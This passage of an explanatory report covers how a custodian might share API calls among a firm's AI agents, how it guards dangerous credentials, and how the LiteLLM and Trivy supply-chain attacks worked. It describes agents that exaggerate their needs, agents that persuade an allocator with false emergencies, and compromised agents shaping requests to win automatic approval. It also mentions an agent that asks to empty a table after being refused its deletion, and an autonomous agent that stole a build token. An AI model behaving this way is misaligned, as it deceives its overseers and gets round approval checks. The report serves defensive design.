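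Payment can also discourage exaggeration under proportional sharing. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a version called the Kelly mechanism, in which agents receive shares in proportion to what they pay. If the three agents pay $20, $50 and $60 for the 100 calls, each call costs $1.30. If the coding agent pays $100 instead of $50, it gets 56 calls, but the price rises to $1.80 per call.

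*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents an auction for a model provider whose computers are too busy to serve everyone at once. Users bid for faster replies, and the prices reward truthful bids. A user can also set a budget and let an automated bidder spread it over time. In experiments, the auction increased the total value to users without losing the speed advantages of SGLang, an existing system for serving models.

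Those users pay for their own bids, whereas the firm's agents spend the firm's money. An agent told only to finish its task has no reason to save money, so it may bid its entire allowance for the next ten calls. If all three agents do this, the one with the largest allowance wins, whatever its work is worth. The firm could instruct the agents to count money saved as a benefit, but the bids would then be reliable only to the extent that the agents followed that instruction.

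*Selling to a principal and a budget-constrained agent* (2022) models a similar problem with human bidders. A firm lets an agent bid on its behalf, although the agent values the object more than the firm does. The agent has to consult the firm only if the price exceeds the agent's budget. Under the selling rule the paper analyses, the firm can lose money on a purchase even if it gains on average. The budget limits how much the agent can overpay, but it doesn't make a bid within that limit a reliable guide to what the object is worth to the firm.

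Some systems use the word "auction" even though the agents pay nothing. In *Agora* (2026), software computes each agent's bid from its estimated chance of success and its cost, then assigns the task to the highest bidder. This is closer to priority by expected value than to an auction.

### What an internal currency can repair

The custodian could issue tokens that agents can use only to bid for shared resources. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes one such currency, called karma. An agent cannot bid more karma than it has. The highest bidders receive the available units, and each pays the lowest winning bid. The system then adds karma to the agents' balances, and the process repeats.

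Spending karma on one call leaves an agent with less for later calls, however many dollars the firm has. If the coding agent spends all its karma on a routine call in the morning, it can't outbid the others for an urgent one in the afternoon. An agent that aims to finish its later work therefore has a reason to bid high only when a call matters. Equal balances also stop the agent with the most money from winning every time. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes giving every user's agent the same initial amount, so that nobody would prefer another user's resources and remaining currency to their own.

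The currency does not help if the agent has no later work to save for. An agent that handles one task and then shuts down should spend everything, because leftover karma is worthless to it. Even a long-running agent may bid badly. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) points out that an artificial currency has no value outside the system that issues it, so bidders have to learn what a unit is worth. The firm also has to decide how much karma each agent receives, and unequal balances raise the same questions as unequal weights.

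For three agents that belong to one firm, weighted max-min sharing is probably a better choice than a currency, because the firm already knows which work matters most to it and can set the weights accordingly. A currency is more useful when the agents work for different principals who can't agree on whose work is urgent.

### What language-model agents do with a shared resource

Researchers have mostly studied shared resources through simulated commons, in which a resource grows back unless the agents take too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which groups of five agents running the same model draw on a resource such as a fishery. Even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Groups were more likely to succeed when their agents could communicate.

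More recent models still overuse a resource when it is scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model share an energy reserve that recharges over time. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each agent had to maintain its own electricity supply and couldn't communicate with the others. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum recharge rate. When demand was 20 percent above that rate, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times the rate, and the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds.

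The researchers also calculated that a central planner could sustain the reserve. Self-interested users could too, if they gave enough weight to later rounds. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain why the agents depleted a reserve they would need themselves. The experiment does not show how agents would respond to a planner, because the planner existed only as a calculation.

Agents can also waste capacity that does not run out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers, one of which had failed and then recovered. In the main comparison, nine agents had one round left, and the larger server could complete six jobs and the smaller one two. When the agents saw a record showing that the larger server worked again, four of the five models sent nearly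 every request there. Out of a possible eight jobs, three of these models completed six and the fourth completed 6.04 on average. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88.

The agents had identical prompts and could not see each other's choices, so they tended to make the same choice. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, raised the average to 7.25 jobs for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini. Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every request to the larger server. A custodian that sees all nine requests could send six to one server and two to the other, but Ezaki and colleagues calculated that result and did not test it.

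### Leaders, binding rules and rulers

Other experiments give the group some form of government. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, gave the agents in GovSim leaders who proposed a policy for each round. Electing them raised the group's welfare score by 55.4 percent and its survival time by 128.6 percent. But each agent still decided how much to take, so the leaders did not control the resource.

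In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents sharing a fishery write binding rules as short programs and vote on them. He ran each setting 40 times, five times for each of eight models. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5 percent without rules to 75.0 percent with them, but the difference was not statistically significant after he corrected for testing several outcomes. When the fishery could not feed everyone, the rules made almost no difference. Nobody starved in 2.5 percent of runs with rules and in none without them.

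In another version of the scarce fishery, one agent could enact rules without a majority. The success rate rose from 2.5 to 15.0 percent, but this increase was also not statistically significant. Starting with a reserve of 100 units raised the rate to 27.5 percent. This suggests that keeping a reserve, as Ye and Tan recommend for budgets, may help more than letting one agent decide.

Central power can also make things worse. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), three agents drew money from a shared pool, and then a fourth agent, the "king", could take everything that was left. Across the six models in the paper's main results, the average survival rate was 76.7 percent lower than with four equal agents. Survival fell to zero for GPT-5 but stayed at 100 percent for GPT-4o. Unlike a neutral custodian, the king competed for the money it controlled. If the firm made the research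 agent the custodian of the API calls, it would create much the same conflict of interest.

Two studies come closer to comparing central and self-organised sharing. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) let four copies of Qwen3.8-27B pass each other the right to read messages. Most of them gave it away, which concentrated the reading in one agent. The group used about twice as many tokens as a group with a built-in central reader, because the agents waited and negotiated. In simulated irrigation, *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) compared central allocation with several versions in which language models helped determine farmers' choices. The simplest of these nearly collapsed. Downstream households did better with central allocation or a tax on the harm that water use caused to others.

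None of these experiments directly tested a custodian, meaning a neutral party that holds a budget or an API key, receives competing claims from language-model agents and enforces an allocation rule. The results are good evidence that agents left to themselves can share badly, but little evidence about which rule a custodian should use.

### A language model as the allocator

The firm can calculate the result of a fixed rule before the agents start work. But a fixed rule doesn't account for the reason behind a request, such as when the coding agent asks for ten extra calls because of a security flaw that attackers are already using. A language model could read that request and move ten calls from background research to the coding agent.

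Models are not especially good at calculating how to allocate resources. *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could assign tasks to agents at the lowest total cost. Larger models did better but cost more to run, and a standard algorithm solves the same problem exactly. *R³-Bench* (2026) found that six flagship models struggled to divide a limited amount of computation among several problems. Larger budgets and access to tools did not consistently fix this.

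A model may be more useful for making estimates that a formula uses. In *ZEBRA* (2026), a model estimates how much each stage of a coding task would benefit from more money, and an optimiser divides the budget. On 150 coding tasks, this worked better than asking a model to divide the budget itself. However, the stages were all parts of the same task, so there was no incentive to exaggerate their needs. Competing agents might exaggerate theirs, and the model would have to base its estimates partly on what they told it.

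The agents could then win resources by writing better arguments. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that frontier models were consistently persuasive in simulated exchanges and that training made even small models much more persuasive. They did not test whether models could persuade an allocator. Rehm's voting experiment is closer, because it shows how much presentation can affect a model's decision about resources. Agents voting on a rule to remove a member approved it 8 percent of the time when the preview named the member who would go immediately, and 55 percent of the time when the rule deferred the removal. Showing them the full code did not eliminate the difference.

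This problem led Hartman to ignore an agent's justification when deciding on credentials. For API calls, the firm can accept some of the risk because a bad decision misallocates only a limited number of calls. It could divide 90 of the 100 calls by the max-min rule, giving the agents 20, 35 and 35, and let a model award the other ten for unusual requests. An agent that persuades the model with a false emergency then gains at most ten calls. If no agent needs the ten reserved calls by late afternoon, the custodian can divide them by the same rule, which brings the shares back to 20, 40 and 40.

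## How credentials that could cause serious harm are guarded

A credential is safety-critical when a single misuse of it could cause serious or irreversible harm. The production key is safety-critical because the firm can lose its customer database if the custodian lets through one wrong command with it. Awarding ten API calls to the wrong agent is a much smaller mistake, which loses the firm a little background research.

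### What makes a credential safety-critical

The harm a credential could cause depends on which operations it permits and whether anyone can undo them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a 0-to-10 scale for grading the actions of the company's coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

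A firm can itself limit the damage from a misused production key by keeping recent backups that the key can't reach. A deleted database then means losing some hours of work. Backups that the same key can delete offer no protection against its misuse.

Damaged physical equipment can't be restored from a backup. Suppose a chemistry laboratory lets an agent run a heated reactor, and one credential allows its holder to raise the temperature limit. A single wrong setting could start a reaction that produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it.

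### Why expiry and cancellation come too late

Short-lived tokens help when damage grows with the number of calls, as it does with the paid API. With the production key, the first call can do all the damage, and an agent following planted text requests the token to use it immediately, so a one-minute token allows the same loss as an hour-long one.

The token is cancelled later still, and it may keep working until the service is notified. Hartman recommends monitoring that can stop an agent partway through its work. This might save most of a database if deletion takes an hour, but not if it takes a second.

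A single-use grant puts the check before the operation, but one deceived or careless approver can still sign it.

### Requiring several parties to agree

Under joint approval, a credential works only when a set number of separate parties agree. The firm might appoint its operations manager, security engineer and database administrator, and require any two of them to approve each use of the production key. No one can approve a use alone, but two of them still can when the third is on holiday.

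The simplest version of joint approval leaves the whole key with the custodian, which counts the approvals. Anyone who takes over the custodian can then use the key without the required approvals. SUDP, by Yu and colleagues, doesn't provide joint approval, because any one approver can unlock the secrets. Each added approver is therefore another person an attacker could deceive.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to split a secret so that any k of n pieces recover it and k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. Suppose the secret is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. To require two parties, the firm picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

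f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17).

The three parties receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, so their shares are 8, 11 and 14. Two points determine a line, so any two parties can find the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0. The first and second parties find a slope of 11 − 8 = 3 and calculate 8 − 3 = 5. The first and third find a slope of (14 − 8) / 2 = 3 and also get 5. The second and third find a slope of 14 − 11 = 3 and calculate 11 − 6 = 5.

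A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The first party knows that the line has the value 8 at x = 1, but each possible secret from 0 to 16 fits that value with exactly one slope. If the secret were 10, for example, the slope would be 15, because 10 + 15 = 25, and subtracting 17 leaves 8. The firm chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Real systems use a very large prime number instead of 17. To require three parties, they add an x² term, because the resulting curve takes three points to determine.

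The scheme also works if the firm loses one of the three shares and a thief copies another. The firm can still recover the key from its two remaining shares, and the thief learns nothing about the key from one share.

The key is vulnerable when the firm uses it, because a machine has to combine two shares and then holds the whole key. That machine could run a command the parties didn't intend, or keep a copy of the key and later act without them. The basic scheme also doesn't detect false shares. If the second party submits 10 instead of 11, the calculation gives 6, with no sign of an error.

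### Signing without reassembling the key

Threshold signatures avoid this step. Each party uses its share to produce part of a digital signature, and the parts combine into a signature that the service can check with one public key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies one such method. It is an informational document from the Internet Research Task Force, so it is not an internet standard.

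The small example shows why nobody needs the whole key. A Schnorr signature contains a number of the form r + c × s, where s is the secret key, r is a random number used once, and c is calculated partly from the message. The first two parties could recover the secret as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Instead, each multiplies its own part of that sum by c, and the results add up to c × s. If c is 3, the first party gets 3 × 16 = 48, which is 14 modulo 17, and the second gets 3 × (−11) = −33, which is 1 modulo 17.

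Each party then adds a random number to hide its share. If these numbers are 4 and 6, the parties send 1 and 7, which add up to 8. Signing with the whole key, 5, would have given the same result, since r = 4 + 6 = 10 and 10 + 3 × 5 = 25, which leaves 8 when divided by 17. No machine calculated the whole key. FROST uses far larger numbers and further safeguards, but the signature parts add up for the same reason.

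Because c depends on the message, the parties approve one operation together, whereas Shamir's scheme only lets them release a key.

The service has to accept signatures of this kind. If it requires an ordinary API key, somebody has to send the complete key. The firm could put a gateway that accepts only jointly signed commands in front of the live system, but the gateway would then hold the production key. A machine that generates the key and distributes the shares has also held the complete key.

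### Whether three AI approvers are three parties

The cryptography checks how many shares are present, not who controls them. If one administrator can log in to all three machines, an attacker who steals that administrator's password can meet any threshold. AI approvers can also make the same mistake as each other, even when they run on separate machines under separate accounts.

Suppose three AI approvers each wrongly approve 5 percent of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, a two-of-three rule lets a harmful request through with probability

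3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent.

If 1 percentage point of each approver's 5 percent error rate comes from errors that all three share, such as being misled by the same phrase, the rule fails about 1.5 percent of the time. That is twice as often as before, even though each approver is just as accurate.

| Approvals required | Harmful request approved, independent errors | Harmful request approved, 1 point shared | Needed request blocked |
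|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 14.3% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 1.0% | 27.1% |

The last column assumes that each approver is independently unavailable 10 percent of the time and otherwise approves the needed request. Requiring three approvals instead of two almost eliminates independent errors, but the shared error still gets through 1 percent of the time. Adding more approvers with the same blind spot would not lower that figure, and requiring all of them to agree would block more legitimate work.

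### How often language models make the same mistake

Measurements suggest that language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

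*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

An approver has only two answers, however, so any two approvers that wrongly approve a request have made the same error. For joint approval, the figure that matters is how often models are wrong on the same requests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into a number of effectively independent votes:

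n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With n = 9 judges and a correlation of ρ = 0.391, the panel provides the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. The items came from a collection built to study human disagreement, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. Approvers may share fewer errors on clear-cut requests.

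*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two responses was better. The shared error in the 5 percent example corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.19. If the correlation were 0.56 and shared errors always affected all three approvers, the two-of-three rule would fail about 3 percent of the time, roughly four times as often as with independent errors.

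On a set of safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60. The three models were right 71 percent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time. Using frontier models from different providers didn't solve the problem, since they were about as correlated with one another as three Gemini models were.

Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.07 on the general set. Hossain and colleagues claim that mixing the two kinds gave the highest accuracy among the combinations they tested. Their results support this on the safety set but not on the general set, where the three frontier models reached 93.3 percent and the mixed group 91.5 percent. Adding a small model to a majority vote is therefore of doubtful value, but it may be useful as an extra approver whose refusal is final. In that role it can't let through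 a request that the others would have stopped, though the group will refuse more legitimate requests.

None of these studies tested models on requests to use a credential, and none included an attacker who writes text to deceive several approvers at once. Such an attacker would probably make the models' errors more correlated. For the production key, it would be safer for the firm to count three AI approvers as one party and require a person as the second.

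### Three tiers of approval

A person cannot examine every request that three agents make. Hartman's CB4A, the broker design that separates decisions from credentials, sorts requests into three tiers.

| Tier | Requests | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk, authorised in advance and normal for the agent | The policy component approves in under 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | Moderate risk and unusual for the agent | A person answers a notification |
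| 3 | High risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves and proves their identity with a security key or passkey |

The coding agent's request to read error logs would be in the first tier, and its request to delete a table in the third. Hartman has each request go to the agent's owner or the team responsible for the service, because they know what the agent is supposed to be doing. If nobody answers a second-tier request within five minutes, the broker refuses it. But elsewhere Hartman has unanswered requests go to a manager or a backup, and he doesn't explain how the two rules work together.

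The third tier requires strong proof of the approver's identity, but only one person has to approve, so the firm would have to add its own joint approval requirement for the production key. Hartman warns that a compromised agent may shape its requests to qualify for automatic approval. The firm should therefore assign destructive operations to the third tier by type, even if they look normal for that agent.

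### How carefully people review agents' requests

The upper tiers protect the firm only if people examine what they approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. They caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers missed most of the commands even early in a session.

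Anthropic ran the study and had an interest in the result, because it later made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. In that mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in a test environment, where a mistake wouldn't hurt them, so people protecting their own database might do better. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but most prompts are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't measure how many dangerous ones they miss.

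The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that a tester approved. Testers stopped only six that it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. A person who approves nearly everything adds very little as a second approver, although people and models may well make different kinds of mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, because the classifier also misses some dangerous actions.

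People did better in a study with shorter sessions and plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the tasks. Still, 12 of 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

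Another group in Yan's study first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but the share of excess actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, but it suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people more careful.

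Approval prompts are also more useful when they show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Someone reviewing a request to use the production key would learn much more from "deletes 48,000 customer records, last backup on Sunday" than from the command itself.

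Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust in the agent, time pressure and the possible consequences. They recommend making it clearer whether an action is reversible, and letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If a reviewer can reject only the single action, an agent that is refused permission to delete a table may soon ask to empty it instead.

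Hartman proposes limiting how many requests an agent can send, requiring approvers to take a break after a run of approvals, and occasionally making a harmless request look suspicious to check whether the approver is paying attention. He concedes that technical measures can't fully solve the problem. A compulsory break can delay an urgent request, so the firm would need a second approver ready to take over.

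### Refusing by default, and emergency access

A broker also needs a rule for when part of it fails. Hartman has the broker refuse to issue credentials if the policy component, the delivery component, the vault or the log is unavailable. If only the approval service is down, low-risk requests continue and requests in the other two tiers stop. If the identity system is down, agents can't start new sessions, but existing identities remain valid until they expire.

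If the intermediary let requests through while the log was down, an attacker could disable the log and then delete the database unrecorded. Refusing requests until the log is repaired removes that advantage, but it also lets an attacker stop the agents' brokered work by disabling the log.

Hartman expects staff under pressure to create unofficial ways around a broker that refuses requests too often, so he includes an official one called break-glass access. Two people acting together can bypass the policy component, for 30 minutes by default. The broker still records what happens, and the firm must review the incident afterwards.

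This procedure helps if the policy component is down or its rules wrongly forbid an urgent repair, but not if the vault is unreachable. Hartman also makes no exception to the rule that the broker issues nothing while the log is down. In his design, the delivery component accepts only decisions signed by the policy component, but he doesn't explain whose signature it accepts when two people bypass the policy component.

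The two people approve a period of access, much like a standing grant, so an agent could make several destructive changes within the 30 minutes. The firm could keep the emergency procedure for the production key but have both people sign each operation.

### When a refusal causes the harm

Refusing by default is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A change to a customer table can usually wait until morning, but if the reactor's cooling pump fails, someone may have to turn off the heat within minutes. If the credential that raises the temperature limit also turns off the heater, and every use requires two approvals, the rule that guards against a dangerous temperature increase can also delay or block an emergency shutdown. In the earlier example with three approvers, a two-of-three rule blocked 2.8 percent of needed requests, and that figure excludes the delay while two people read each request.

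The laboratory can avoid this by separating the power to shut the reactor down from the power to restart it or raise its limit. Any one operator, or the agent itself, may use the shutdown credential, which can only bring the reactor to a safe state. Restarting the reactor or raising the limit requires two people. A mistaken shutdown might ruin a batch, but that is a much smaller loss than an explosion. The shutdown has to be designed for that reactor, though, because a command that cut all power would also stop the cooling.

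The firm can do the same with its live system. If the coding agent finds that a new release is corrupting orders, it could use a narrow credential to pause them, while deleting data or resuming orders would still need joint approval. An attacker who controls the agent could use that credential to keep the shop closed for a while. The firm has to decide whether it prefers that risk to letting corrupted orders accumulate while it looks for a second approver. The answer might be different for a hospital's medication system.

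A credential for stopping a system also has to work when the broker is down. Industrial machines often have an emergency stop button that needs no login or network connection. Similarly, the firm could give the engineer on duty a credential that pauses the online system without going through the broker. The firm would have one more credential to protect, but a thief could use it only to pause the system.

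## What makes a custodian trustworthy

The central objection to custody is that it removes secrets from many agents by gathering them in one place. The custodian's rules limit what an attacker can do after taking over the coding agent, but an attacker who takes over the custodian may get every key it holds.

Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into each of the firm's three agents in a given year, independently, and a 2 percent chance of breaking into the custodian. If every agent has a copy of the same API key, the attacker gets it with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, compared with 2 percent if only the custodian holds it. If each agent has a different key, the firm would still lose fewer keys on average with a custodian, but the chance of losing all three in one year would rise from 0.1 to 2 percent. A firm whose keys are much more dangerous together than separately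 might reasonably decide not to keep them all with one custodian.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs reach many model providers through one interface, so it often holds API keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the added code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that imitated one of LiteLLM's own. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malicious code in the second version ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

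The attack began with a different product, a security scanner called Trivy. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces it to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw took an access token from Trivy's build system. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the attacker may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner.

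LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy every time it built a new release. *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, gives three reasons why this exposed the company. Every build step shared one environment, the long-lived credentials for publishing releases were in environment variables, and nobody had pinned Trivy to a known version. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read the credentials, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM.

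LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the packages about 40 minutes after they were uploaded. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the time as 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible, partly because PyPI received the first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is later than LiteLLM says the packages were blocked.

The LiteLLM malware took whatever it found on machines that had installed the package, including machines that had never run a gateway. Nobody broke into a central store of customers' keys, and LiteLLM's hosted service and official Docker image were unaffected. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* nevertheless concludes that AI proxies become "high-value collateral" in such attacks because they concentrate keys, and Hartman, who designed the CB4A broker, uses the case to show the danger of keeping many credentials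 in one process. LiteLLM's own build system is a better example of concentration, because one bad component there could read credentials that only another step needed. A custodian that runs other people's software can fail in the same way.

### How much the attackers took

Hartman writes that the campaign stole more than 300 GB of compressed credentials affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. LiteLLM's statement, one of the two sources he lists for the incident, includes neither figure. Pluto Security, which compiled reports on TeamPCP, labels both 300 GB and about 500,000 credentials as "self-reported" and applies them to a campaign of 37 incidents. BleepingComputer, in an article reposted by Fixed Intel, cites sources who described about 500,000 data thefts, many of them duplicates, but it could not confirm the number. The sources therefore use 500,000 to count identities, credentials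 and thefts, and neither figure reliably measures the LiteLLM attack.

Better evidence appeared in August in InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, which describes a 153 GB archive of stolen data that the security company Hudson Rock obtained. The archive contained 433,909 files, and Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records of automated software builds to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, counted more than 2,500 organisations, but warns in *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) that this kind of reconstructed exposure does not confirm that an organisation was compromised.

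InfoStealers attributes the whole archive to LiteLLM, which is probably wrong. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that the attackers had collected data from 2,085 of them, or 95 percent, before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed. The timing fits the Trivy attack much better. Some of the harm is still well established. The Hacker News reports that the company Mercor acknowledged being affected by the LiteLLM packages, and that the European Union's security team, CERT-EU, traced the theft of about 91.7 GB from a European Commission cloud account to Trivy.

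### Five kinds of misconduct

Outside attackers, a dishonest operator, and mistakes in the custodian's software can each lead to five kinds of misconduct.

| What the custodian does | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks a key | It decrypts each key only for the moment of use and can contact only a short list of addresses | The key is in its memory during that moment |
| Acts without permission | The service itself checks a signed approval for each operation | Most services check only the key |
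| Refuses service | The firm has a second custodian or an emergency credential | The firm has one more thing to protect |
| Favours some agents | It follows a published rule, so others can recalculate the shares | It can still delay some agents' requests |
| Falsifies the record | A separate party stores the log, and the firm compares it with the service's records | An entry can be false from the start, or both parties can collude |

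A short list of permitted addresses would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from reaching the attackers' server, but it might not have stopped the leak. SOCRadar found that when the malware could not send its data to that server, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there. A custodian that manages GitHub credentials has to be able to contact GitHub, so its list would have to include GitHub's addresses.

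Signed approvals restrain agents more than they restrain the custodian. Yu and colleagues trust the custodian in their SUDP protocol only to check approvals, redeem them and briefly use the secret, but even brief use leaves room for abuse. When a manager approves adding a column to the customer table, the custodian decrypts the production key, and a dishonest custodian could also use it to delete the table. The database would accept both commands because both use the same valid key. To prevent this, the database would have to check the approval itself, for example by accepting only jointly signed commands.

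Refusal is harder to prevent by technical means, since whoever runs the machine can always turn it off. How easily a custodian can favour an agent depends partly on the allocation rule. Under first come, first served, the custodian can do it just by reading that agent's requests first, and the record will look correct. Under max-min fairness, the order of requests doesn't change the shares, so the custodian would have to ignore or alter a request, which the agent that made it can notice.

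### Separating decisions from keys

CB4A divides the custodian so that no single break-in gives an attacker everything. Hartman sets out what an attacker gains at each point.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| The agent | The agent's identity, until it expires |
| The software that issues identities | The ability to submit requests, but not to approve them |
| The policy component | Automatic approvals, but no keys |
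| The delivery component | Active credentials, within the limits set by the vault's hardware |

The hardware in the last row is a hardware security module, which stores keys and can use them without releasing them. It limits what the delivery component can take, but many services require the key itself, which the delivery component must then hold in memory. Hartman calls this risk "irreducible" for brokers that issue temporary tokens. To make a break-in harder, he has the component run without a command shell and connect to as few other machines as possible.

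According to Hartman, an attacker who controls the policy component can obtain only automatic approvals, because a person must still approve risky requests. But the delivery component relies on the policy component's signature, so the attacker could falsely claim that a manager had approved the deletion of a database. To prevent this, the delivery component should check the manager's own signature before issuing a credential for a risky operation. Hartman requires approvers to sign their responses but does not assign this check to the delivery component.

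The separation also fails if both components depend on the same thing, such as an administrator with access to both or a malicious library that both load. LiteLLM's new build system is meant to avoid the problem of a shared malicious library. Dholakia and Jaff plan to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, so that a scanner never runs next to the publishing credentials. They are also replacing long-lived credentials with temporary ones.

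### How remote attestation works

Whoever administers a machine can normally read its memory, including any key in it. To prevent this, SUDP needs protected hardware called a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor encrypts and closes even to the operating system. Before handing over a key, the firm can use remote attestation to check that a custodian is running in such an environment.

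Suppose an outside company runs the custodian, and the firm wants to send it the production key. When the custodian's program starts, the processor measures it by computing a hash of the code and its initial settings. The program creates a public and private key inside the protected area. The firm sends a random number, and the hardware produces a report with the measurement, the random number and the program's public key, then signs it with a hardware-protected key. The manufacturer's certificate shows that this signing key belongs to a genuine processor.

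The firm verifies the certificate and the signature, and checks that the random number is the one it sent, which rules out an old report. It also compares the measurement with the hash of the version it expects. If everything matches, the firm encrypts the production key with the public key from the report, so that only the program that the processor measured can decrypt it.

After attestation, the firm knows that a genuine processor started this exact code in a protected environment, but not whether the code is correct, how it will treat data it reads later, or whether the operator will keep it running. Attestation also does not authorise anything, so a custodian with a perfect report can still carry out a harmful request if its rules allow it.

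If the custodian's software had included the malicious LiteLLM package, the processor would have measured it accurately. A firm that compared the measurement with the vendor's latest release would have found a match and sent its key to malware running inside the protected area. The properties that Yu and colleagues define do not cover malicious code from suppliers.

A firm can do better by building the program from source code it has reviewed and using the hash of that build for the comparison. LiteLLM found malicious code only in its published packages, not in its public source, so the hash of a firm's own build would have differed from that of the published package. This works only if the same source always produces an identical file. PyPI recommends a simpler precaution, which is waiting a few days before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions,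 but it also delays urgent security fixes unless the firm makes exceptions for them.

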